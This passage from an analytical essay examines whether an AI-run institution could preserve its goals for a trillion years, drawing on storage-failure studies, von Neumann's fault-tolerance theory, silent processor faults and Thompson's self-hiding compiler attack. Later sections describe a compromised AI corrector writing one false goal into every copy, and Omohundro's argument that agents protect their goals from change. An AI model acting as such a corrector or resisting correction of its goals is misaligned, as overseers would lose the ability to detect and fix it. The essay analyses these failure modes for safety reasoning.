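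Hardware also fails in groups. In *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, Ford, Labelle and colleagues (2010) studied a year of failures in tens of Google storage clusters, each with 1,000 to 7,000 machines. They counted failures as a burst if each began within two minutes of the next. Bursts of at least two machines accounted for 37% of failures, compared with the 8% expected if failures were unrelated. Some bursts followed power cuts, and others came from planned upgrades that restarted machines one after another.

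They then modelled how long a piece of data would stay available on average before too few copies were working. Converted from days to years, their results are:

| Copies in one cluster | If machines failed independently | With the observed bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,400 years | 400 years |
| 3 | 3.7 million years | 19,000 years |
| 4 | 7.5 billion years | 380,000 years |
| 5 | 25 trillion years | 6.6 million years |

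With five copies, assuming that failures are independent raises the estimated lifetime from 6.6 million years to 25 trillion. Bursts of failures usually spare some machines, so another copy still helps, but it multiplies the lifetime by 17 to 46 rather than by 2,000 or more. These figures measure the time until data is temporarily unavailable, not permanently lost. They are approximate, since the model was off by factors of about three and five in two clusters where Ford and colleagues compared it with measurements.

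Bursts also make prompt repair less useful, and Finnveden's scheme depends heavily on prompt repair. For one code in the study, making repair ten times faster reduced unavailability by only 6% when the model included bursts.

Baker, Shah and colleagues (2006), in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, use a different model for archives. When one copy fails, the expected time until the next failure shrinks by a factor α, which is less than one. If a copy lasts a time T on average and takes a time R to repair, r copies last about

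T × (αT/R)ʳ⁻¹.

In their example, a disk lasts 1.4 million hours and takes 20 minutes to repair. Each extra copy multiplies the lifetime by about four million if failures are independent, but by only ten at the lowest α they consider reasonable.

Baker and colleagues also list ways that distant copies can fail together. One administrator may have access to all of them, or they may all need the same encryption key. On September 11, 2001, one organisation's systems switched from a destroyed data centre in New York to a second across a river. But the chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching the second centre, which eventually could no longer run unattended.

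A single faulty update can reach machines all over the world. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent one to computers running its software, and Microsoft estimated that it crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 90 minutes, but many machines could not restart until someone repaired them by hand. The distance between the machines did not protect them, because they received the faulty update through the same network that delivered their regular updates.

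### Distance and detection

Finnveden and colleagues could accept nearly all of this evidence, because they assume independence only for small hardware errors. For larger faults, they rely on keeping copies far apart and detecting the faults. Large faults often stop a machine at once, and engineers can design systems to flag anything suspicious. Only destruction synchronised across the world could then remove every copy. They name two exceptions, a global catastrophe and intelligent action.

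Storing copies in separate data centres is a strong reply to the evidence about floods, power cuts and shared equipment. In Ford and colleagues' model, four copies divided between two data centres last about 77 times as long as four copies in one cluster, even if recovery between the centres takes a day. With a more efficient code and recovery within an hour, data stored across two centres lasts 3.3 trillion years. However, the model assumes that different data centres fail independently, so it shows the benefit of distance only when nothing else connects the sites.

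The reply works less well for design flaws, which have no location and may go unnoticed for a long time. The cosine mistake got past 200 acceptance tests and then caused between 71 and 206 failures per million cases in the affected programs. Finnveden and colleagues could class a bad update as intelligent action, but they discuss that exception in terms of rebels and rivals, whom the institution can watch and suppress. CrowdStrike's update instead came from the company responsible for protecting the machines. Finnveden and colleagues do name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about threats of worldwide destruction, because centralised power might let a hack do global damage that would be impossible in a decentralised world.

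An institution can defend itself against bad updates by installing each one at a single site and waiting. If a flaw appears during the wait, the institution loses only one copy. This works for a flaw that crashes machines within minutes. But if a flaw needs conditions that arise once in 10,000 years, a century of waiting has only a 1% chance of revealing it. An institution that stops updating avoids new flaws but keeps its old ones, and over a trillion years it will meet some very rare conditions that could trigger them.

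### Disasters larger than a planet

Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that natural catastrophes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a collapse without recovery. That is about 10⁻⁶ a year, a hundred million times the rate that a trillion-year institution can tolerate.

The paper argues that an AI civilisation would be much safer from natural disasters than humans are. Pandemics do not affect computers. Asteroids and supervolcanoes do worldwide damage mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight for years, and machines with nuclear power or enough stored energy could wait for it to clear. Asteroids much larger than the one that killed the dinosaurs could melt the Earth's surface, but they are much rarer. The paper concludes that such a civilisation should last at least millions of years, which seems reasonable but is far less than a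 trillion.

Complex life on Earth has one or two billion years left, and the Sun will probably swallow the planet in seven or eight billion. All copies kept on Earth therefore face a common-cause failure at a roughly known date, less than a hundredth of the way through a trillion years.

An institution with a longer aim has to keep copies around other stars. Finnveden and colleagues think a few neighboring solar systems would be enough, with messages taking only a few years to travel between them. Repair would be very slow, but redundancy can compensate. Suppose that replacing a lost system takes a thousand years, and that each system has a 1% chance of being lost in that time. A trillion years contains a billion such periods. The chance that six independent systems all fail in the same period is 10⁻¹², so the chance of total loss is about 0.1%. The 1% is a guess, but even at 10%, eleven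 systems would keep the chance of total loss to 1%.

The assumption of independence is again doubtful, because all of these systems might run the same flawed software. A universe-wide disaster would also reach every copy. Finnveden and colleagues mention a "Big Rip", in which the expansion of space tears everything apart, and note that standard cosmology does not predict one. Past experience cannot show that such events are rare enough. Thirteen billion years without one would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, more than 20,000 times the allowed rate. Even this bound is too favourable, since nobody would be left to record an event that destroyed everything. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, a post about the Google study on the blog Perspectives, makes a similar point, that two thousand years of history would not have helped anyone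 predict an aeroplane hitting the World Trade Center.

In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will prevent travel beyond a few dozen nearby galaxies. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution that controlled its own group of galaxies would then never face outside interference again. But it also couldn't get outside help for the remaining 85% of the trillion years. It could keep copies at many stars, but if every copy had the same flaw, no outside group with a different history could correct it.

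The calculation also changes if the aim is for every group of galaxies to keep the goal, as in a lock-in covering all of them. More groups then mean more chances of failure. If a thousand isolated groups each have an independent 99% chance of keeping the goal, the probability that they all do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

### Using different designs

The usual remedy for shared flaws is diversity. Baker and colleagues recommend varying hardware, software, administrators and organisations as well as locations. They report that the British Library planned for its archive's hardware and software to become more varied over time, and made sure that no single administrator could affect more than one copy. Buying disks in stages also adds variety, because disks from one batch have the same age and internal software. However, diversity leads to higher prices and requires more training.

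Storing copies of an AI on different machines does not interfere with error correction, because the machines can all hold the same file. The copies should match bit for bit, so a computer can find damage without understanding what the bits do. Using AIs with different designs does interfere, because their bits differ even if they pursue the same goal. The institution can compare only their behaviour, and someone has to judge whether a difference is an error. Even when the systems agree, they may share the same mistake in judgement.

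This problem arises even for programs that do geometry. In an earlier trial of the interceptor task, correct programs sometimes appeared to fail because they calculated in a different order and got slightly different numbers. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all their programmers a function that compared numbers with limited precision. That reduced precision contributed to the cosine fault.

Some systems have a safe state to fall back on when their two programs disagree, so they don't have to decide which program is right. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the wing's slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if they disagree by more than a set amount for long enough. The crew can then continue safely with backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned signals red when its two programs disagreed.

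An institution could compromise by keeping the same goal file everywhere but varying the machines and programs that store and check it. This would protect the file against a flaw in any one machine or program, but not against a flaw in the file itself. For example, if the file stored a mind that misunderstands a rule in rare situations, every copy would have the same misunderstanding.

### Breaking a lock-in on purpose

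Formation Research proposes adding noise to a controlling AI's weights to temporarily weaken its control, so that others can reverse a bad lock-in or replace it with something better. The organisation's founder acknowledges that the noise would probably make the AI less capable in general, whereas people would want to reduce only its ability to control them.

Noise in a single copy would last only until the next daily repair pass. Suppose rebels randomly flip 1% of the bits in each of five copies between two passes. A bit stays wrong only if at least three of its five copies flipped, so about one bit in 100,000 would be wrong after repair. But if the rebels write the same false bits into any three copies, those bits win the majority vote and the repair pass copies them to the other two.

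Random noise is a much less effective attack than a coordinated change. Both require access to most of the copies at nearly the same time, so both fall under Finnveden and colleagues' exception for intelligent action. Such attacks would be as useful against a good institution as against a bad one.

Building the instability in from the start would be easier. Error correction preserves whatever is in a file, including an instruction to degrade or stop working after a century. Formation Research suggests limited lifespans of this kind, and regular restarts that either return an AI's goals to an earlier state or make the AI relearn them.

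However, Finnveden and colleagues recommend frequent resets for the opposite purpose, to keep goals from drifting. A restart breaks a lock-in only if the AI returns to a state that lacked the goal, or if rivals take control during the interruption. Otherwise it repairs any drift and makes the lock-in more stable. Formation Research limits its proposals to roughly human-level AI, and concedes that built-in restarts would fail if the AI could change its own architecture.

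### Errors that multiply

In the calculations so far, a corrupted copy remains a single bad copy until someone repairs it. But if copies make further copies, an error that helps a copy multiply will become more common. The number of errors in one generation then depends on the number in the previous one, even if each new error arises independently.

Suppose one copy in 10²², roughly the number of stars in the observable universe, has a change that gives it 1% more descendants per generation. If both versions can keep multiplying, the changed version becomes as common as the original after ln(10²²)/ln(1.01) generations, or about 5,100, and after that a majority vote would select the error. With a 10% advantage, this takes about 530 generations.

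Scientists have discussed this problem for space probes that build copies of themselves. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that an advanced civilisation would send out such probes, and that they would soon fill the galaxy. Since we see none, he concluded that no such civilisation exists. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would not build them, because uncontrolled replication could consume the galaxy. Designers could program the probes to stop copying themselves at a certain number, but a probe that lost this instruction would have more descendants than one that kept it.

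In 2015 the biologist Axel Kowald argued that errors would destroy self-replicating space probes. No machine has perfectly accurate parts, and a slightly faulty probe may build an even worse one. He concluded that designers with limited resources would choose probes that eventually broke down, so each civilisation would have working probes only in a small region around it.

A checksum, a short string calculated from the whole file, makes unnoticed errors in the copied information extremely unlikely. A probe calculates the checksum of each new copy, compares it with the original's, and discards the copy if they differ. With a good 256-bit checksum, a randomly damaged copy has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of passing, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. Even if all 10²² copies were damaged, the expected number that passed would be about 10⁻⁵⁵. Making 10²² damaged copies every second for a trillion years would raise this only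 to about 3 × 10⁻³⁶. Errors also do not accumulate over generations, because every probe uses the original's checksum.

The machine that does the checking is much less reliable than the checksum. Suppose one copy in a thousand is damaged, and the machine wrongly accepts one damaged copy in 10¹⁵. It would then accept about 10,000 damaged copies among the 10²² total. Three independent checks would make accepting even one damaged copy very unlikely, but three machines with the same design flaw might all accept it. A checksum also doesn't help if a compromised checker replaces both the file and the checksum.

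Kowald's argument also covers the probe's physical parts, which can be faulty even when its blueprint is perfect. Probes could test new parts against the blueprint and scrap the bad ones. His conclusion therefore seems to depend on designers accepting less accuracy to save resources. An institution that cared more about preserving its goal than about growing quickly could choose to use those resources on accuracy.

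Some variation would remain even without random copying errors. Finnveden and colleagues expect this because an institution would use different AI systems in different settings, with different inputs. They think this variation would be relatively small, that frequent resets would reduce it, and that supervisors would notice a bug that spread itself. But rival powers could send out settlers with different goals from the start. Selection could then favour some goals over others without any copying errors. Accurate copying would strengthen this selection, because descendants would reliably inherit whatever made their ancestors successful.

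Robin Hanson described such a future in a 1998 paper, which Finnveden and colleagues cite as an alternative to their own view of space settlement. He imagined settlers racing outward from star to star. The settlers at the front would increasingly be the kinds that travelled and reproduced fastest, even if they used up resources that others would have saved.

Finnveden and colleagues reply that an expedition with stable values would keep them however far it travelled. They also suggest that AI systems might be equally good at practical tasks whatever their final goals. An AI that wanted to build temples and one that wanted to plant forests would then settle new stars equally fast, since both would need the territory.

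This answer is good when a goal does not restrict how its holders expand, but weaker when it does. Settlers who had to leave half of every solar system untouched would probably lose the race to rivals without that rule, even if every copy of their goal remained perfect. To protect such a goal, an institution would have to stop its rivals from launching at all. The 2022 paper includes preventing unauthorised space travel among the things a dominant institution may need to do.

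## Correction carried out by parts that also fail

The petabyte calculation assumes that the daily vote makes no mistakes. But the machine that reads the five copies of each bit, counts them and writes back the majority value has parts that occasionally fail too. A second machine that checks the first can also fail. The fourth premise of the strong argument is that the correction machinery works and is honest. Deliberate corruption of that machinery is a separate problem, but a well-developed theory describes what happens when its parts fail at random.

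In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures from 1952, published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could compute reliably if every part sometimes failed. One of his examples is a memory that stores a single bit by sending it round a loop. If the bit flips with probability ε on each trip, the memory's advantage over a coin toss is multiplied by 1 − 2ε each time. With ε at 1%, a bit that starts out right has only a 57% chance of being right after 100 trips. The computer scientist Péter Gács (1986) states the general rule that information held anywhere in such a machine decays unless something actively maintains it.

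### A majority gate that makes mistakes

Von Neumann's remedy was the majority gate, a component with three inputs that outputs whichever value at least two of them carry. Suppose three identical circuits feed the gate, and each is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. As with three copies of a stored bit, the majority is wrong with probability

Θ = 3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³.

Now let the gate itself give the opposite of the right output with probability ε. The final answer is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, which has probability (1 − ε)Θ, or if the majority is right and the gate fails, which has probability ε(1 − Θ). (If both go wrong, the two mistakes cancel.) Adding these gives the new error rate:

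η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

A long computation repeats this step many times, so the long-run error rate matters most. If gates fail 1% of the time and circuits start with a 10% error rate, one round of voting lowers the error rate to 3.7%. The next three rounds lower it to 1.4%, 1.06% and 1.03%, where it stays.

To find this resting level in general, set η′ equal to η. One solution is always 1/2, where the output is no better than a coin toss. Dividing that solution out leaves

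(1 − 2ε)η² − (1 − 2ε)η + ε = 0,

and the smaller root is

η = ½ [1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))].

For ε = 0.01, this is about 0.0103. A root below 1/2 exists only if ε is less than 1/6. With worse gates, the error rate approaches 1/2. If each gate fails 20% of the time, for example, an initial error rate of 10% grows to 22%, then 27%, and continues towards 50%.

Each vote adds a few errors, and the next vote removes most of them, so correction doesn't require a perfect final checker.

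A whole computer is harder to protect than a single repeated vote because its gates also have to combine signals that are supposed to differ, so one wrong input can spoil the output. In the worst case, the error rate rises from η to ε + 3η in one step. Von Neumann therefore put votes between the computing steps and proved that this controls errors if each gate fails less than 0.73% of the time. He saw no deep significance in this limit, and later designs do better. *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* (Pippenger, 1986) shows that alternating one correcting step with one computing step works for gates that fail up to about 1.6% of the time, and takes about twice as long as a computation with perfect gates. With more correcting steps, the scheme tolerates failure rates up to about 9.5%.

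The exact threshold depends on the kind of gate. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, puts it at (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%, for formulas built from two-input gates. Majority gates with more inputs tolerate more noise. By a formula in Sun (2025), *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, a five-input majority gate can reduce errors if it fails less than about 23% of the time. Sun also explains a proof by William Evans and Leonard Schulman that no design can compute reliably on large inputs if its three-input gates fail more than about 21% of the time. Ordinary computers run for long periods without these precautions, so their components must fail far less often than these limits allow.

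### Bundles of wires and what they cost

Voting alone can't make the final answer more reliable than the last gate. If that gate fails 1% of the time, the whole machine fails at least that often, however many votes came before. Von Neumann got round this by replacing every wire, including the output, with a bundle of N wires. He counted a bundle as a 1 if at least 93% of its wires carried a 1, as a 0 if at most 7% did, and as a malfunction if the share was in between.

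Computing on bundles increases the share of wrong wires, so a restoring stage has to follow each computing stage. In the simplest version, each majority gate takes three wires from the bundle. If 10% of the wires are wrong and the gates work, about 2.8% of the outputs are wrong. The wires must be shuffled between stages so that each gate gets inputs with unrelated errors. Without shuffling, a signal in a machine with loops can return to the gate it came from, and an error can keep reproducing itself.

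This method requires gates that fail less than about 1.07% of the time. If gates fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, a bundle of 10,000 in about three in ten billion, and a bundle of 20,000 in about one in 10¹⁸. Von Neumann's example was a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that was to run for eight hours between errors. It would have needed bundles of about 14,000 wires, far too many for the technology of 1952. But 25% more wires would have made it about 1,600 times as reliable.

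For very long computations, this steep improvement matters more than the large number of wires needed at the start. A machine performing 10¹⁸ basic operations a second would perform about 3 × 10³⁷ in a trillion years. For a 1% chance of any malfunction in that time, each operation must fail with a probability of at most about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰. By von Neumann's formula, that takes about 45,500 wires per bundle, compared with about 42,000 for a billion years. Even with such unreliable components, running a thousand times as long increases the number of wires by less than a tenth.

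Finnveden and colleagues rely on the general form of this result. If a computation has w operations, each must fail with probability well below 1/w. Failures become exponentially rarer as hardware is added, so the hardware needed for each operation grows only as log w, and total operations grow as w log w. They acknowledge that the votes can fail too, but say a good design can keep this from affecting more than a small fraction of the hardware.

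Pippenger notes that von Neumann's argument for this overhead was heuristic, and that Roland Dobrushin and Sergei Ortyukov later proved it. They also found functions for which the logarithmic factor is unavoidable. A constant factor is enough for many others, including, in a certain mathematical sense, almost all functions. In 1996, Daniel Spielman improved on the older scheme by combining von Neumann's ideas with Reed–Solomon codes, which protect many pieces of data together. According to Finnveden and colleagues, a large parallel computer using his scheme needs more processors only by a factor that is a power of a logarithm, and the chance of error becomes exponentially small in the number of processors.

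### Memories that repair themselves

Preserving a goal file should be easier than general computing, since the machinery only has to keep a fixed string. Michael Taylor showed in *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) that a memory can keep its data even if every part is unreliable, including the parts that make the repairs. A companion paper, *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968), extended the result to computing with the stored data. A. V. Kuznetsov developed the memory scheme further in 1973.

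Taylor used low-density parity-check codes. They resemble Hamming's code, but each check covers only a few bits and each bit belongs to only a few checks, however long the block is. To repair a bit, the circuit estimates its value from each of its checks and takes the majority. *Quantum Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (2025) explains that this works with faulty gates because the number of steps needed to repair a bit doesn't grow with the length of the block. Engineers can therefore use a longer and stronger code without making each repair more likely to go wrong.

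Such a memory "lasts" as long as a perfect decoder could still recover the original data from it, even though some of its bits are probably wrong at any given moment. Chilappagari and Vasic (2007), in *Reliable Memories Built from Unreliable Components Based on Expander Graphs*, explain that a stricter definition would be hopeless, because a fault in the last step of reading could always spoil the result. The theorem guarantees that for any length of time and any acceptable risk of failure, some large enough memory keeps the risk below that level. It doesn't guarantee that any one memory will last forever, so a trillion-year memory may have to be larger than a billion-year one, just as the number of backup copies has to grow.

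Taylor modeled two kinds of fault. In one model, faults are temporary, and a part that fails on one use is no more likely to fail on the next. In the other, parts fail permanently, but working ones replace them at regular intervals. Both models assume that different parts fail independently.

Chilappagari and Vasic weaken the assumption that faults are independent. They allow faults to occur in the most harmful places, provided that no more than a fixed fraction of the parts fail at once. Suppose a code can cope as long as no more than 1% of its bits are wrong, and each repair round removes at least a fifth of the errors. If 1% of the bits are wrong before a round, at most 0.8% are wrong after it. New faults in the memory and the repair circuit can then affect up to 0.2% of the bits per round without pushing the total over the limit. Under these conditions, the memory never fails. But the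 guarantee now depends on the limit on simultaneous faults instead of on independence, and a power cut or a bad batch of chips could exceed that limit.

Nobody knows the minimum hardware such a memory needs per bit of data, including the repair circuit. Taylor proved that a finite amount is enough, but his method doesn't give the minimum, and *Performance of LDPC Codes Under Faulty Iterative Decoding* (2008) calls finding it a long-standing open problem.

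Other memories need no separate repair circuit. The mathematician Andrei Toom studied a grid in which every cell repeatedly takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. If all the cells start at 0, any island of 1s created by errors shrinks from its north-eastern corner, because the corner cell's northern and eastern neighbours are still 0. Toom proved in 1980 that an infinite grid of this kind retains its starting value forever if errors are rare enough and the chance of several particular errors happening together is no greater than if they were independent. This holds even if all the errors are in the same direction. A finite grid eventually loses its starting value, but the time this takes grows roughly exponentially with the grid's side length.

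Toom's grid stores only one bit. Gács designed a row of cells that can carry out computations of any length, even though each cell has a small constant chance of error at every step. Groups of cells act as larger, more reliable cells, groups of those act as still larger ones, and so on. In *Self correcting two dimensional arrays* (1989), he also discusses Manuel Blum's question about a serial computer whose memory tape never has errors but whose small read-write unit can fail. Gács thought that making even this machine reliable would probably take a construction like his own. So even if a goal were recorded perfectly, whatever reads it would still need fault tolerance.

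### How often to repair

In theory, then, an institution can make faults in the correction machinery as rare as it likes, but in practice it will have to accept some risk. That risk affects how often it should compare the copies. Waiting longer gives bits more time to flip, but every repair pass is another chance for the machinery to do damage.

Suppose each pass has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of writing a wrong value into every copy of some bit. The flip rate and the petabyte of data are the same as before. If the institution keeps five copies and repairs them every t days, the chance of a failure per pass is

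10⁻¹⁵ + 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ × t³,

where the second term is the chance that three copies of some bit flip between passes. Dividing by t gives the risk per day, which is lowest when t is about 1.2. With seven copies, four must flip, the second term becomes 1.4 × 10⁻²⁶ × t⁴, and the best interval is about 390 days.

| Copies of each bit | Best repair interval | Expected failures in a trillion years | Expected failures with daily repair |
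|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 days | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 390 days | 0.001 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 35 years | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

If the institution keeps repairing daily, the extra copies hardly help, since nearly all the remaining risk comes from the repairs. The copies are useful mainly because they let the institution repair less often. This applies only to slow, scattered bit errors. When a whole site burns down, staff should still replace it at once.

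The figure of 10⁻¹⁵ is only an example, and nobody could confirm it by observation, because daily passes would produce one such event about every 2.7 trillion years. If the true figure were a thousand times higher, the best schedule would give about 45 expected failures with five copies but only 0.2 with seven, so extra copies also protect against a bad estimate. The 35-year interval is also unrealistic because drives wear out sooner, and copying data to a new drive is a write that can go wrong. Rewriting one copy at a time and checking it before starting on the next would be safer, because a single bad pass could then never change the majority.

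Energy is not a serious obstacle. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If every daily pass erased and rewrote all the bits in seven petabytes, a trillion years of passes would take at least 5.9 × 10¹⁰ joules, or about 16 megawatt-hours. Real hardware uses far more. Seven petabytes would fill 350 disks of 20 terabytes each, which at 7 watts per disk would use about 21 megawatt-hours a year. Even so, the Sun gives off enough energy in a fifth of a millisecond to run those disks for a trillion years.

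### Processors that silently give wrong answers

*Quantum Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* treats the decoder as perfect because chips are now so reliable. This is reasonable for many purposes, but operators of large data centres have found processors that produce wrong results without crashing or reporting an error.

*Cores that don't count* (2021), by Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google, reported a few defective processor cores per several thousand machines. One core made a consistent mistake when encrypting data and the matching mistake when decrypting it, so testing the core by having it decrypt its own output returned the original data. Any other core decrypted that output to gibberish. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, published the same year by Harish Dixit and colleagues at Facebook (now Meta), described a similar problem. One processor calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³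 as 0 instead of 156. A program used such results as file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and lost their contents. Tests across hundreds of thousands of machines found hundreds of faulty processors.

Defects this rare are far below the thresholds for reliable computation, but they break the assumption behind those thresholds that a part fails with the same probability each time, whatever it did before. Von Neumann himself called this assumption unrealistic, since the failure rate could depend on the inputs, the part's history and its surroundings, and could differ between parts. A faulty core may give the same wrong answer every time it meets a particular input. Running the calculation three times on that core and taking a vote is then no better than running it once, and the encryption error shows that a core can pass its own check. The institution can deal with this by running each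 copy of a calculation on a different processor, preferably of a different design.

The same faults occur in the hardware that trains AI systems. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Jeffrey Ma and colleagues trained language models on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of such faults, and compared the results with those from healthy machines. Most of the errors in individual calculations were small, but during training they could lead to different weights and sometimes made the model's performance suddenly worse. Redundant storage can't repair this damage, because the institution would archive the altered weights as the original.

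### Machinery that builds its own replacements

In all of these models, the chance that a part fails stays the same however many errors the machine has made. Over a trillion years, the institution would have to rebuild its correction machinery many times, using factories built by earlier factories. Errors in one generation could then raise the failure rate in the next.

The chemist Leslie Orgel described this danger in living cells in 1963. Cells use proteins to make proteins, so errors in existing proteins may introduce more errors into the next ones. He suggested that this feedback could end in an "error catastrophe" that kills the cell, and that it might help explain ageing.

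A simple model shows when this happens. Suppose each generation of parts has a failure rate equal to a base rate *r* plus *a* times the failure rate of the generation that built it. If *a* is less than 1, the failure rate settles at *r*/(1 − *a*). With *r* at 0.1% and *a* at 0.5, it never goes above 0.2%. If *a* is more than 1, the failure rate grows without limit. With *a* at 1.1, parts that start with a failure rate of 0.1% pass von Neumann's limit of 1/6 after about 30 generations, and from then on majority voting can't reduce errors.

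Orgel accepted in 1970 that the catastrophe was not inevitable, because the error rate could settle at a stable level. Later experiments mostly failed to find the rise in faulty proteins that his theory of ageing predicted. Protein-making machinery has also kept working for more than three billion years, although this is partly because natural selection removed the lineages in which it failed.

An institution could keep *a* well below 1 by building every part from the stored design rather than from the previous part, and by testing each one before use. It would also need to replace its testing equipment occasionally. If it tested new equipment only against the old, small inaccuracies could build up over many replacements, so it would need a fixed standard that any generation could measure again from scratch. This is easy for a majority gate, which has only eight possible input combinations,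 each with a correct output known in advance.

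## Correction run by a system that may be compromised

AI systems would do much of the comparing and rewriting, and people can't test them as completely as they can test a majority gate. An AI system might pass every test and still write something false when given the opportunity, so premise 4 requires honesty as well as reliability.

A faulty corrector makes mistakes regardless of their effects, while a dishonest one chooses its changes for their effects. A simple program controlled by an intruder counts as dishonest, even if it has no intentions of its own. Random errors usually turn a rule into nonsense, which someone is likely to notice, but a chosen change can alter the rule's meaning while keeping it clear and workable.

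### Why fault tolerance does not cover dishonesty

The theorems about unreliable parts rely on good parts outvoting bad ones. A dishonest corrector can defeat this as follows:

1. Each theorem limits how many parts go wrong at once, by assuming either that failures are rare and independent or that only a fixed fraction of the parts fail.
2. Each part writes to only one or a few places, so a limit on bad parts is also a limit on wrong bits.
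3. A repair program with permission to rewrite every copy removes the limit on wrong bits. It is only one bad part, but it can produce any number of them.
4. If it writes the same false version everywhere, the next repair pass finds every copy in agreement and has nothing to correct.

Once most copies are wrong, voting preserves the false version. If gates fail 1% of the time, von Neumann's formula gives an error that grows from 60% to 65%, 71% and 79% over three rounds of voting and settles at about 99%.

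Extra copies do not help either. If one repair program can write to all five copies in Finnveden's scheme, the risk is at least the chance that the program is compromised, and using fifty copies would not lower that chance. The program is a common cause that can affect every site, so the earlier limit of one such event in 100 trillion years applies to it.

### What a code restores

An error-correcting code doesn't record which valid word was stored first. In Hamming's seven-bit code, 0111100 (the number 12) and 0101010 (the number 2) are equally valid. Suppose a dishonest corrector replaces the 12 with the 2. If a loyal technician later restores the third bit to 1, the word becomes 0111010, and the correction procedure treats the restored bit as an error and changes it back to 0.

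Codes and checksums are good at catching unauthorised changes that bypass the normal write procedure, such as a flipped bit or an intruder's edit to a single copy. When an authorised change goes through that procedure, the machine routinely calculates new check bits for it. If a committee approved an amendment it had misread, or engineers archived a retrained AI without noticing that its goal had shifted, error correction would preserve the mistake exactly.

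If an institution keeps backups of its goals for one year and discovers a mistake two years after it was made, every backup contains the mistake. Storage is cheap enough to keep every version forever, but someone then has to decide which version is right, and whoever decides may already hold the changed goal.

That decision-maker would also have a motive to keep its current goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that most goal-directed agents will protect their goals from change. An agent judges any proposed change by its current goal, and a future self with a different goal would usually do less to achieve the current one. He gave the example of a book-loving agent that someone alters to enjoy burning books. The altered agent would destroy the books it had collected, so the agent has reason to resist the change beforehand. He allowed for exceptions,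 such as an agent that makes itself vengeful so that others believe its threats.

This motive makes an institution more stable while its goal is intact. But the argument does not depend on how an agent acquired its goal. An AI that already enjoyed burning books would guard that goal just as carefully, and could use the institution's codes, copies and repair passes to do so. The resulting lock-in could last as long as the one Finnveden and colleagues describe, but it would preserve a goal that nobody intended.

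### A compiler that hides its own flaw

A compiler translates the source code people write into code a computer can run, and it is a well-known example of a program that can preserve its own corruption. Engineers often write a compiler in its own language, then use the old version to translate the new one. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how a corrupted old version can pass its corruption on to the new one.

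He began with a harmless case. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler for the language C to accept a new symbol for the vertical tab, a character whose number is 11. The programmer writes 11 in the compiler's source code and compiles it once. The new compiler can translate the symbol, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source code with the symbol. The number no longer appears in the source code, but each compiler passes it on to the next.

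Thompson then used the same method to hide a flaw. One change made the compiler add an extra password whenever it translated the program that checks logins. A second made it insert both changes whenever it translated a compiler. Once he had compiled this version, he could delete both changes from the source code. Anyone could then read every line and find nothing wrong, but recompiling the source with the altered compiler would put both changes back.

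Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson successfully used the compiler against another group at Bell Labs, which never detected the attack. *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes on the lecture, relays a different story, in which a colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. If that is true, a copying error exposed the attack, and more accurate copying would have kept it hidden.

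An institution that stores its goal as readable text could have the same problem. Error correction can keep every copy of the text perfect while the software that acts on it contains something that isn't in the text. Rebuilding that software from the original text would not help if the corrupted software did the rebuilding. Thompson used a compiler as his example, but said he could have used any program that handles other programs, or even a processor's microcode, where a flaw would be much harder to find.

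A second, unrelated compiler can expose this kind of flaw. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a suggestion that Henry Spencer had posted online in 1998. In the simplest case, a tester uses another compiler, T, to check whether compiler A matches its published source code. The tester first compiles A's source code with T. The resulting program should do the same job as A, although its bits will differ because T translates code differently. The tester then uses this program to compile A's source code again. If A matches its source code, the final result should be identical to A, bit for bit, because two correct versions of a program give the same output for the same input. The two will differ if A contains something that is not in its source code.

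A never runs during these two steps, so it cannot interfere with them. Having A rebuild itself would be a much weaker test, because Thompson's compiler would reproduce its own flaw and pass.

The method requires that T interpret the language as A's source code requires, and that A always give the same output for the same input. The tester also needs good reason to believe that T, the comparison program and the computers contain nothing that would alter this test. T can be slow, and can even be malicious in ways that do not affect the result. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under his stated assumptions, and tried it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and the widely used GCC.

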